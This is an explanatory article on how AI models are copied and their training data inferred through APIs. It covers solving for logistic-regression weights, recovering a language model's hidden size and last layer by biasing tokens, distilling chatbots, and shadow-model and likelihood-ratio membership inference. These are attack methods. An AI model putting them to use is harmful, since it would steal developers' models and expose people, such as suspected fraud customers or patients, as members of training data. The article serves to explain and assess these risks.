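# Who can copy an AI model or infer its training data through its API

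## What an AI model's API gives away, and who can reach it

An AI model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Its developer collects the examples, called the training data, and runs an algorithm that adjusts a large set of numbers, called the weights, until the program's outputs fit the examples well. The resulting model is a function that computes an output from an input and the weights. It would still work if the developer deleted the training data.

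Most people use an AI model without having a copy of it. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and offers an application programming interface, or API, through which people or programs send queries and receive answers. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025) defines an API more generally as a collection of commands that fixes how two pieces of software communicate. Callers usually identify themselves with an API key, a secret string that lets a program use the API under a particular account. Someone with query access can send inputs and read outputs, but does not see the weights or the training data.

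A hypothetical bank wants to score payments for fraud. It trains a model on its records of customers it once investigated, including both those who turned out to be fraudsters and those the investigators cleared. The model takes the details of a transaction, such as the amount, merchant, time and place, and returns the probability that it is fraudulent. At first only the bank's staff can query the model, and they are not allowed to read the investigation records. Later the bank gives a retailer access so that the retailer can check orders before shipping them. Later still, the bank opens the API to the public.

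### Permission to query and permission to read

The bank's records sit in a database that is separate from the model and has its own list of authorised readers. The server that answers queries doesn't need to hold any of those records. Staff with permission to read the database can open a file and see a name, a date and an outcome, while staff with permission to query the model get back a number about a transaction they typed in.

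But the training algorithm computed the weights from the records, and the model computes its answers from the weights. If the bank removed one customer's file and trained the model again, the weights and some of the answers would probably change slightly. Whether anyone could detect such a small trace from outside depends on the model. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), thinks it is unsafe to assume that nobody can, as people normally do. The ICO's *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI* describes attacks that sometimes succeed, and notes that the attacker may be a customer who is authorised to use the model.

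Query access also exposes the model's behaviour, which the records alone do not contain. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) described a tension between offering an open query interface and keeping the model confidential. They named fraud detection as a case where confidentiality is critical, because someone who learns how the model decides can often avoid detection.

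### What comes back from a query

APIs differ a good deal in how much they return. The common forms are:

- a label, such as "fraud" or "not fraud"
- a probability or other confidence value, such as the bank's score of 0.83
- token probabilities: a language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and some APIs report how probable the model made the likeliest candidates for the next one
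- an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the input, arranged so that similar inputs get similar lists
- free text, as from a chatbot.

For this reason, the US standards agency NIST treats query access as a matter of degree. Its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes access by how much information the output contains and how much control the caller has over it, for instance through a setting that makes chosen tokens more likely.

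The bank's model shows why a probability reveals more than a label. Suppose it is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model. It describes a transaction by $d$ numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}} \quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

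The caller chose $x$ and the API returned $p$, so each query yields one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknown numbers. With 20 numbers per transaction, 21 varied queries would normally determine all of them. If the API returned only "fraud" or "not fraud", with the cut-off at 0.5, each query would show only whether $w \cdot x + b$ was above or below zero, and infinitely many sets of weights would fit. The caller would have to search for the boundary between the two labels. Tramèr and colleagues found that working from labels alone took up to 100 times more queries, so a bank that withholds the probability slows copying but doesn't prevent it.

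Token probabilities can expose facts about a model's design. A language model's last step multiplies an internal list of $d$ numbers by a fixed matrix to produce a much longer list of scores, one for every token in its vocabulary. The list of scores can therefore vary in at most $d$ independent directions. Anyone who collects enough full lists can count the directions and learn $d$, the model's hidden size, which many companies keep secret. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used this method on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo for under 1,000 US dollars and estimated its hidden size at about 4,096. The API returned only a few probabilities per query, but an option for biasing chosen tokens let them reconstruct the rest. This result applies to one API in 2024, and a provider can change what its API returns.

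An embedding carries hundreds or thousands of numbers per answer, so it should reveal a lot. But a copy of the model has to reproduce all those numbers, and *Model Extraction*, a short guide from the US research organisation RAND, rates models with such complex outputs as harder to copy, though still feasible. Free text has no probabilities attached, but a paragraph of it can be used as an example to train another model, and occasionally it repeats a passage of the training data word for word.

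### Copying the model, or learning about its data

Model extraction means using a model's answers to recover its parameters (the weights and constants) or to train a copy that behaves like it. A copy may give nearly the same answers with quite different weights. Vassilev and colleagues define extraction as obtaining information about a model's architecture and parameters. *Extract AI Model*, an entry in the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, instead defines it as collecting a model's answers and using them to train a separate model that mimics the original. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. It is a routine technique when one company owns both models, and is called adversarial distillation when the teacher's owner forbids it.

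Training-data inference means learning about a model's training data from its answers. One form, membership inference, is deciding whether a given record was in that data. The ICO says the seriousness depends on what membership reveals. It matters little if the data covers a large slice of the general population, but a great deal if everyone in it has dementia or HIV. The bank's model is a serious case because it was trained only on customers under investigation, so membership shows that the bank once suspected a person of fraud, even if it later cleared them. If the bank had trained the model on all its customers, membership would show only that a person banks there.

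Model inversion estimates unknown attributes of people in the training data, or what a typical input looked like. Property inference is an attempt to learn something about the data as a whole, such as what share of the investigated customers came from one district, without identifying any of them.

MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* covers both copying a model and inferring its training data. Copying a model can also expose training data, because some kinds of model, such as support vector machines, store part of that data by design, and an exact copy would include those records.

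### Four things to know about an actor

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* defines an adversary broadly, as any individual, group, organisation or government that carries out harmful activities or intends to. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot) argues that a model extraction attack only makes sense once the adversary's goal, capabilities and knowledge are specified. With an API, capability depends on what a person can reach and how often, which vary independently. Assessing any actor therefore means establishing their access, prior knowledge, query budget and motive.

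Access covers which inputs the actor can choose, which outputs come back, and whether the actor is authorized to use the model. An analyst at the bank might fill in every number the model uses, or might enter only the raw payment and let the system calculate values such as the distance from the customer's last purchase. Tramèr and colleagues call these direct and indirect queries, respectively. Indirect queries give the caller less control, because the caller may not know how the system converts a payment into the model's inputs.

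Prior knowledge ranges from none (a black-box attack) to full knowledge of the system (white-box), and most of the interesting cases are in between. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows how a system represents its inputs, which they say matters in finance. The bank's analysts probably know this from their ordinary work. Knowledge about people also helps, because membership inference starts from a record that the actor already has. Someone who knows a customer's payment history is therefore much better placed than a stranger.

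The query budget is the number of queries an actor can make before money, a usage limit or detection stops them. Chandramouli and Butcher give 100 requests a day on a free plan and 10,000 a day on a paid one as examples of typical limits. In a teaching example from MIT's 2023 lecture *Data Privacy and Security*, a company assumes that nobody can send its image model more than 1,000 queries an hour. For comparison, Tramèr and colleagues copied four small models on Amazon's and BigML's services with between 650 and 4,013 queries each. The largest of those jobs would take about 41 days on the free plan and about four hours under the lecture's limit, and it would use less than half of one day's allowance on the paid plan. A limit loose enough for ordinary business therefore does little to protect a small model like the bank's. Limits also usually apply per account, so an actor can get a larger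 budget by using many accounts.

What counts as a successful attack depends on the attacker's motive. Jagielski and Papernot distinguish theft from reconnaissance, which prepares for a further attack. A thief wants to stop paying for the API or to sell a rival product, and is happy with a copy that corrects the original's mistakes. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a copy that makes the same mistakes. A fraudster studying the bank's model, for example, wants to find its mistakes because they are the fraudulent payments that go through. An analyst curious about one neighbour may need only a few queries and no copy of the model.

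### Internal, partner and public

Chandramouli and Butcher sort APIs by how exposed they are. An internal, or private, API links systems inside one organisation. A partner API serves outside organisations under an agreement, and a public API is open to a wide audience of customers. The bank's model passes through all three types.

These degrees describe whom the owner means to serve, but other people may also get in. The same paper warns against trusting a caller for being "internal", and recommends that a system check every caller's authorisation wherever the request comes from. According to *Threats through use*, by the software-security foundation OWASP, an attacker may get past such a check by posing as an authorised user, being one, exploiting a software vulnerability, or signing up where the model is publicly available.

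The table applies those routes to four kinds of actor. An insider is an employee, contractor or partner whose work gives legitimate access to some part of the system. An intruder is an outsider who breaks in or uses stolen credentials. Organised criminals and competitors differ from these two mainly in motive and budget, and can use an insider's or intruder's routes as well as their own. A further route is through an access reseller, a service that sells use of a model through accounts it holds, often hiding the real user. Chinese access resellers are called transfer stations.

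| Actor | Internal API | Partner API | Public API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Work account, or an internal program that calls the model | The same, plus the partner's own staff and contractors | The same, plus an ordinary customer account |
| Intruder | Stolen staff credentials, or a weakness in the network or software | The same, plus the partner's systems and its API key | A customer's stolen API key; often no need to break in |
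| Organised criminals | A recruited insider or an intrusion | The same, plus the partner's staff, or test purchases through its shop | Signing up, stolen keys, or an access reseller |
| Competitor | No ordinary route | Becoming a partner, or working through one | Signing up, perhaps against the terms of use, or an access reseller |

Exposure accumulates from left to right. When the bank opens its API to the public, its analysts keep their accounts, and they still know more about the model's inputs and individual customers than almost any new user does. The main changes are that more people can send queries and the bank knows little about them.

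The test purchases in the partner column don't require an API account. MITRE's *AI Model Access* treats reaching a model through a product that uses it as a separate route. Once the retailer checks its orders with the bank's model, every shopper who places an order on its website indirectly queries the model. The shopper controls only a few of the inputs, must place a real order for each attempt, and sees only whether the order goes through. That result is a label, and a noisy one if the retailer also refuses orders for other reasons.

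## How a model is copied through its answers

A copy of a model can have the same weights as the original, give the same answers with different weights, or just do the same job about as well. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish two measures of success. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the original's answer, errors included. For an original $f$, a copy $\hat f$ and a correct answer $y$:

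$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr[\hat f(x) = y] \qquad\qquad \text{fidelity} = \Pr[\hat f(x) = f(x)]$$

Suppose the bank's fraud model misjudges 10 of 100 payments. A copy that gives the same answer on every payment, including the 10 mistakes, has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. A copy that judges every payment correctly has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity, because it disagrees with the bank's model on those 10 payments.

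Both numbers depend on the inputs in the test, since a copy can agree with the original on ordinary payments and disagree on strange ones. Jagielski and colleagues call a copy functionally equivalent if it agrees with the original on every possible input. For many models, this is the closest copy anyone can make from answers alone. A neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots, passes its input through layers of simple units. A common type of unit multiplies its input by a weight and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The next layer multiplies that output by another weight. Weights of 2 and 3 produce the same final number as weights of 1 and 6 for every input, so nobody can tell from the answers which pair the model uses.

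### Solving for the weights

With a logistic regression, the answers do determine the weights. Take a version of the bank's model that describes a payment by only two numbers, with weights $w = (0.8, -0.5)$ and constant $b = -1$. The equation from earlier, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$, then gives a caller all three numbers in three queries:

| Query $x$ | Returned $p$ | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Conclusion |
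|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1.0 | $b = -1$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.450 | −0.2 | $w_1 + b = -0.2$, so $w_1 = 0.8$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.182 | −1.5 | $w_2 + b = -1.5$, so $w_2 = -0.5$ |

Three queries are enough to find three unknowns only if the queries are varied enough. If the caller had sent (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), none of the answers would have depended on the second weight.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on logistic regressions they had trained on public data. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. At Google's prices in 2016, a copy would have cost less than 10 US cents. The amount of training data made no difference, because the number of unknowns is the same whether the bank trained on a thousand files or a million.

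Rounding the probabilities gives limited protection. The table already rounds to three decimals, so the caller would really calculate weights of 0.799 and −0.503. With two decimals, the weights would be 0.794 and −0.522, and the constant would be −0.995. With one decimal, the API would return 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the caller would get weights of 0.847 and −0.539 and a constant of −0.847. These estimates are poor, but they have the right signs and roughly the right sizes, and further queries would reduce the error. Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on similar models with more than two possible labels. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack using only labels.

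Rounding protects some decision trees much better. A decision tree puts each case through a series of questions until it reaches an end point with its own label and confidence score. Tramèr and colleagues used the score to recognise the end point, then changed one input at a time to find which questions led there. When they rounded the scores to three or four decimals, different end points became harder to tell apart, and the attack did much worse on most of the classification trees they tried.

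If the bank returns only labels, all three queries in the table come back as "not fraud", just as they would from a model that never flags anything. The caller has to find where the label changes, which is at (1.25, 0) along one axis and (0, −2) along the other. Those two points determine the boundary but not the weights, since weights of (1.6, −1.0) with a constant of −2 give exactly the same boundary. The caller therefore can't tell from labels alone how quickly the probability rises, though a fraudster who only wants payments approved may not care. For their logistic regressions, Tramèr and colleagues found that an established boundary-search method took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving the equations. They could also get a copy that agreed on more than 99% of tested inputs with 827 queries. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, 2,050 queries would have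 cost about 20 cents.

### Where exact recovery stops

Neural networks have many more unknowns, and no simple formula solves their equations, so Tramèr and colleagues fitted the weights numerically for networks with one hidden layer of 20 units. When the API returned probabilities, their copies agreed with the original models over 99.9% of the time, using 5,410 queries on average. When it returned only labels, 108,200 queries gave about 99.2% agreement. The researchers were unsure whether making more queries to copy a model would still be cheaper than paying to use the API.

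Jagielski and colleagues directly recovered the weights of networks with one hidden layer. The output of such a network is made up of flat pieces that meet at creases, and each crease is where one unit switches on or off. Comparing the slopes on either side of a crease reveals that unit's weights. The method assumes that the API returns raw scores at 64-bit precision, about 16 significant digits. They also proved that the number of queries needed for some networks grows exponentially with the network's width, so no method can be efficient for all networks.

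None of this carries over to large language models, for reasons that Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) list in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A language model takes tokens as input, so the caller can't change an input by a tiny amount and measure how the output changes. It also contains components that the older methods can't handle, is orders of magnitude larger, and returns numbers of limited precision. But the researchers did find a way to recover the last layer.

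Write $W$ for that layer's matrix, $z$ for the internal list of numbers it multiplies (the hidden state) and $h$ for the length of that list (the hidden size, or width). A toy model with four tokens and $h = 2$ might have

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A prompt that produces the hidden state (1, 0) gets the scores (1, 0, 1, 2), and one that produces (0, 1) gets (0, 1, 1, −1). A prompt that produces (3, 2) gets (3, 2, 5, 4), which is three times (1, 0, 1, 2) plus twice (0, 1, 1, −1). Every other prompt gives a mixture of the same two lists. Someone who sees only the scores can therefore work out that the hidden width is 2.

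When Carlini and colleagues queried Pythia-1.4B, a model with public weights, the number of independent directions rose with each query until it reached 2,048, the model's true width, and then stopped rising. Their estimate was off by at most one for five of the six open models they tested. It was 11 too low for GPT-2 Small, apparently because that model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

The lists also reveal most of what there is to know about $W$, because they span the same space as its columns. What they can't settle is the choice of coordinates inside the model. For any invertible $h \times h$ matrix $G$,

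$$(WG)(G^{-1}z) = Wz$$

so a model with final layer $WG$ and correspondingly altered hidden states would return the same scores. This is what it means to recover the layer "up to a linear transformation".

No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned full lists of scores, so they reconstructed the lists by biasing chosen tokens, as described earlier. With OpenAI's permission, they attacked five of its models as the API stood on January 1, 2024. Four of them are in the table:

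| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish those of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. The researchers did not extract the final layers of these two models, so the table gives estimates for them. Finlayson and colleagues found the same weakness at about the same time.

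These prices no longer apply, because OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after learning of the attack, to block it or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues proposed, among other remedies, that providers stop users from biasing tokens and getting probabilities in the same request, since combining the two made the attack about ten times cheaper. They warned that other settings might leak the same information.

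This result exposes only a small part of a model. The open model LLaMA 65B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden width of 8,192, so its final layer holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. That layer can't answer a question by itself. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below it and no immediate practical consequences of knowing it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks one layer deeper, but it shows how the size of certain bottlenecks affects the scores, which is far less than recovering the weights. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) cite the 2024 attack as a sign that stealing the capabilities of frontier models takes only a modest investment. This treats one layer as if it were the whole model, and the same survey calls complete recovery impractical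 for models with billions of weights.

### Training a look-alike

Anyone who wants a working copy of a large model therefore has to train one. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set out the usual objective, which is for the student to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities as well as the correct answers. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains that this helps because an input to which the teacher gives two high-probability labels probably lies near the boundary between them, which a single label wouldn't show.

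Trained models tend to put nearly all the probability on one label, so the method first evens out the list by dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ greater than 1. Suppose a teacher gives "genuine", "stolen card" and "hijacked account" the scores 4, 2 and 0. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At $T = 2$ they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the less likely labels have more influence on the student. The student's training then minimises a weighted sum:

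$$L = \alpha\, T^2\, H(\tilde p^{\,\text{teacher}}, \tilde p^{\,\text{student}}) + (1-\alpha)\, H(y, p^{\,\text{student}}), \qquad H(q,p) = -\sum_k q_k \ln p_k$$

The tildes mark probabilities at temperature $T$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the teacher's probabilities relative to the correct answers $y$. The cross-entropy $H(q,p)$ is smallest when $p$ equals $q$. The factor $T^2$ keeps the balance between the two terms roughly constant when the temperature changes.

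Someone copying a chatbot usually can't do this. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) gives two reasons: proprietary models often don't reveal their scores, and different families of models divide text into different tokens, so the lists wouldn't line up anyway. The student instead learns to predict the text that the teacher wrote. If $x_i$ is a prompt and $y_{i,t}$ is token number $t$ of the teacher's reply, training minimises

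$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_t \ln P_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

where $P_\theta$ is the probability that a student with weights $\theta$ gives to that token after reading the prompt and the reply so far. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, and one to which it gave 0.9 adds 0.11. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in an AI newsletter, would rather call this training on synthetic data, because distillation in the 2015 sense is not possible through such an API.

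Zhao and colleagues divide the work into writing queries, collecting replies and training the student. The queries have to cover whatever the student should be able to do. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built one set of 6,000 question-and-answer pairs by asking ChatGPT for more examples like ten they already had. For a broader set, they gathered nearly 90,000 examples that people had already published, including conversations shared on the web. They didn't need OpenAI's API for these, so a provider monitoring its own traffic would not have detected the collection.

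The copier can then throw out bad replies. For mathematics problems, copiers commonly keep only the replies in which the teacher's final answer matches a known solution. Bad replies are much harder to identify for essays or advice. The last stage is usually fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, on the replies that remain.

### What sets the cost

The API bill is the number of replies times their average length in tokens times the price per token. For example, 800,000 replies of 5,000 tokens each come to 4 billion tokens, which would cost $40,000 at a hypothetical price of $10 per million. A small company could afford this, and it is likely to be a minor part of the total cost if the student model is large.

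The data a copier already has matters at least as much as the cost of the queries. Jagielski and colleagues copied a model that reads digits in photographs of house numbers with 97.4% accuracy. Using 4,000 queries in the ordinary way, they got a copy with 94.3% accuracy. With a technique that also learns from unlabelled images, they got 95.8% from only 250 queries, but they gave the attacker all 73,257 of the original training images, without the labels. A copier without such a collection would need more queries or end up with a less accurate copy.

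The main asset for someone copying a language model is the base model, the existing model that they fine-tune. It has already learned grammar, facts and some programming from an enormous amount of text, and the teacher's replies are a small addition. Gudibande and colleagues found that switching to a larger base model improved their students far more than adding more ChatGPT replies did. Good base models are now free to download, so copying costs much less than it would if the copier had to train a base model from scratch.

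### How much ability comes across

Gudibande and colleagues trained student models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of examples. In initial tests, crowd workers rated about 70% of the student models' replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

Then the researchers ran tests with definite answers. Natural Questions, one of those tests, asks for facts of the kind found in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31, and the students scored as follows:

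| Base model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After imitation on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on a broad mix of conversations made the students worse at answering factual questions and did not improve their results on tests of general knowledge and programming. But the students had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model, before this training, also used a list 13% of the time, and the student with the most training did so 81% of the time. A second reply from ChatGPT itself did so 83% of the time. The crowd workers seem to have rewarded confident, well-organised text without checking whether it was true.

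In the right-hand column, the larger student closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT after training on only 6,000 examples aimed at one kind of question. Even in 2023, the evidence was that imitation could transfer a specific skill but was bad at transferring all of a model's abilities at once.

Results since 2025 are much more favourable to the copier. They mostly concern reasoning models, which write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning six open models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, on 800,000 examples to pass on R1's way of reasoning. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the fine-tuned models with 32 and 70 billion weights beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and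 mathematics.

Distillation can be compared with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) collects two such comparisons from the developers' reports. A model distilled from R1 averaged 71.55 across a set of benchmarks, against 58.45 for a counterpart trained only with reinforcement learning. The French company Mistral made the same comparison with a model of 24 billion weights and found a much smaller gap, 60.71 against 58.91. Distillation did better both times, but the margins differ too much for either to be much use in predicting the result for another model.

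I don't think these results contradict the 2023 paper. Gudibande and colleagues argued that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has, which is what a student does when it learns to work through a problem step by step. Imitation also worked in 2023 on tasks that were well represented in the training examples, as mathematics and coding are here. But the base models were also better and the examples more numerous this time, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from the traces.

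*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) tested how much reasoning traces add to what a student learns from actions and answers. The students learned to carry out tasks on websites from records of a stronger model doing so. A student trained on records with full reasoning completed 41.5% of the test tasks, compared with 33.6% when the reasoning was removed. Cutting each block of reasoning off after 500 characters was worse than removing it (31.0%), and cutting it off after 250 was worse still (26.8%), perhaps because the student learned to stop in the middle of a thought. Full traces therefore added about 8 percentage points, but the student also learned from actions and answers alone. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI also found that students learned more from exact traces than from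 summaries.

DeepSeek and Mistral could read their own teachers' reasoning traces in full, but an outsider often can't, because many APIs return only a summary of the reasoning or none at all. Researchers have responded by training students on substitute reasoning reconstructed from final answers, as *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) does. Hiding the traces probably makes copying less effective, but a student can still learn a fair amount from final answers.

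The best teacher doesn't always produce the best student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) tested many teacher-student pairings and found that teachers with 671 and 235 billion weights often did worse than one with 32 billion. Teachers from an unfamiliar family of models also tended to give poorer results. The style of reasoning matters too. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), researchers encouraged one of two almost equally accurate teachers to reason more briefly, and the two teachers' students differed noticeably. A copier can't know in advance whether the most capable API will be worth paying for, and may have to train several students to find out.

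The kind of teacher can determine whether distillation helps at all. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained very small students, with 0.6 billion weights, to write summaries. Students of a reasoning model scored 75.1 on a quality checklist, compared with 88.6 for the teacher itself. Students of a non-reasoning model of the same size scored 56.9, which was no better than the base model without distillation.

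### What a copy lacks

A trained copy usually lacks some of the original's mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues imagined an attacker with every advantage, including the original's exact training data and settings. They trained small models to recognise items of clothing and compared the copies with the original. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of images altered to fool the original, and 60.2% of random-noise images. Even when the attacker also used the same random starting weights and order of examples, agreement on ordinary images reached only 93.7%, because tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic made the training runs diverge.

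Tramèr and colleagues got above 99% on smaller networks, so the 93% figure isn't a general ceiling. The drop on unusual inputs seems more likely to generalise. A copy can do well on typical payments and still predict poorly on the unusual ones that a fraudster would want to exploit.

A copy also lacks behaviour that the collected replies never displayed. ChatGPT often declined to produce offensive text, and the students of Gudibande and colleagues became less toxic as they trained on more of its replies. By contrast, in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained American open models on the output of a Chinese model that censored its answers on politically sensitive topics. The students got better at financial reasoning and did not become more censored, perhaps because replies about finance contain little to censor. However, the study is weak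 evidence that the financial ability came from the teacher, because the students did just as well when they learned from their own output, and because the study comes from CTGT, a company that sells AI models for finance.

The most expensive thing a copier doesn't get is the training process that made the original good. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by an employee of the AI company Zyphra, says that developers mostly use distilled data to give a model a starting point, and that the major gains in capability come from reinforcement learning afterwards. This is compatible with DeepSeek's result, because a developer can use both methods, and small models seem to gain more from a good teacher than large ones near the frontier do. According to Interconnects, most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the student's own attempts, which a copier can't replace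 with text from another model.

It is less clear how far a copier can get. Epoch AI's *keeping up with the gpts* argues that training on a rival's output mainly helps a company catch up, though catching up may make it easier to overtake the rival later. According to Interconnects, a student model can sometimes surpass its teacher, as when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus that had helped to train it. But Anthropic owned both models and had all the data and computing power it needed to improve the student beyond the teacher's level.

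## How training data is inferred from a model's answers

A copy of the bank's model would show how it scores payments in general. To find out whether the bank once investigated a particular customer, someone would need a sign that the customer's file was in the training data. The usual sign is confidence, because a model tends to be more confident about records from its training data than about new ones.

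This happens because training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the training records. The loss on one record is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct label. A model with enough weights can get these losses close to zero, partly by learning patterns that hold for all payments and partly by fitting the peculiarities of single records. Those peculiarities don't help with new records, so the model does worse on new records than on its training records, a gap known as overfitting. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained models on three standard image datasets. All three models labelled every training image correctly, but they labelled only 90%, 65% and 60% of new images correctly.

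The bank's logistic regression has only 21 adjustable numbers, so it can hold few of the peculiarities of a thousand files. Suppose the bank replaces it with a large neural network.

### Shadow models

An attacker who gets back a probability of 0.95 doesn't know whether that is high for the record in question. To deal with this, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained several shadow models, which imitate the target but are trained on data the attacker chooses. They ran records through each shadow model and labelled its outputs "in" or "out", depending on whether the record had been in that model's training data. Then they trained another model to tell the two groups apart, and used it to classify the target's outputs on the records they cared about.

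The shadow models need training data that resembles the target's. Shokri and colleagues tried a noisy version of the real training data, records generated from statistics about the population, and records synthesised by querying the target until it classified them confidently. An attacker using either of the first two needs only one query to the target for each record they want to check, so a limit on queries would hardly matter.

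The researchers attacked models that Google's and Amazon's services had built from 10,000 records of retail purchases, without knowing what kind of model either service used. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for random guessing. Against Google's, it was still 90% when all the shadow data was synthetic. The attack was also more than 70% accurate on a model trained on Texas hospital records, where being in the training data shows that someone was a patient.

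### Allowing for how easy each record is

A simpler attack uses no shadow models. It flags a record as a member of the training data if the model's loss on it is below a fixed cut-off. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a model trained on 25,000 pictures, with another 25,000 as non-members, and it was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, which should have been the most likely members, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest losses were all non-members, so the attack was good at identifying pictures that were not in the training data, which is rarely what an attacker wants to know.

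The attack failed on members because some records are easy for any model. A good fraud model is confident that a customer's weekly supermarket shop is genuine, whether or not that customer's record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes the same problem in models of text and other sequences, where a single cut-off can't separate easy non-members from hard members.

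Carlini and colleagues therefore asked how confident a model would be about each record with and without that record in its training data. They trained up to 256 shadow models on random halves of the data, so that half of the models had trained on any given picture. For each picture, they converted the models' confidence in the correct label into log-odds, which roughly follow a bell curve, and fitted one curve to the "in" models and one to the "out" models. The test compares the two curves at the value that the target returns:

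$$\phi = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{\mathcal N(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal N(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

Here $\mathcal N(\phi; \mu, \sigma^2)$ is the height at $\phi$ of a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A larger likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ is stronger evidence of membership. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem in statistics, no test with the same rate of false alarms can detect more members than a cut-off on the true likelihood ratio. The attack only estimates that ratio, from one number per model, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the attack is the best possible.

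Suppose the bank's model gives a probability of 0.95 to the correct label for two customers' payments, which makes $\phi$ about 2.94 for both. The first customer has odd spending habits, and shadow models average 3.0 on her payment if they trained on her file and 1.0 if they didn't. The second customer is typical, and the averages are 3.1 and 2.9. If the standard deviation is 1 throughout, the ratio is 6.6 for the first customer and 0.99 for the second. The same probability is therefore fairly good evidence that the first customer's file was in the training data, but almost no evidence either way about the second's. People with unusual records are more exposed than an average over all customers would suggest.

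The attack takes little computation for small models. One of the image models took six minutes to train, so training 256 would take about 26 hours. The attacker can also train all the shadow models in advance, without the records in question, and then check whether the target's confidence is higher than expected from those models. This version takes less computation and caught at most a fifth fewer members at the same low rate of false alarms. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still ranks the likelihood-ratio test as the state of the art for attackers who can train enough shadow models.

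But the attacker must already have the record and its correct label, and the API must return a probability. Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks could work as well when the API returns only a label.

### What a positive result is worth

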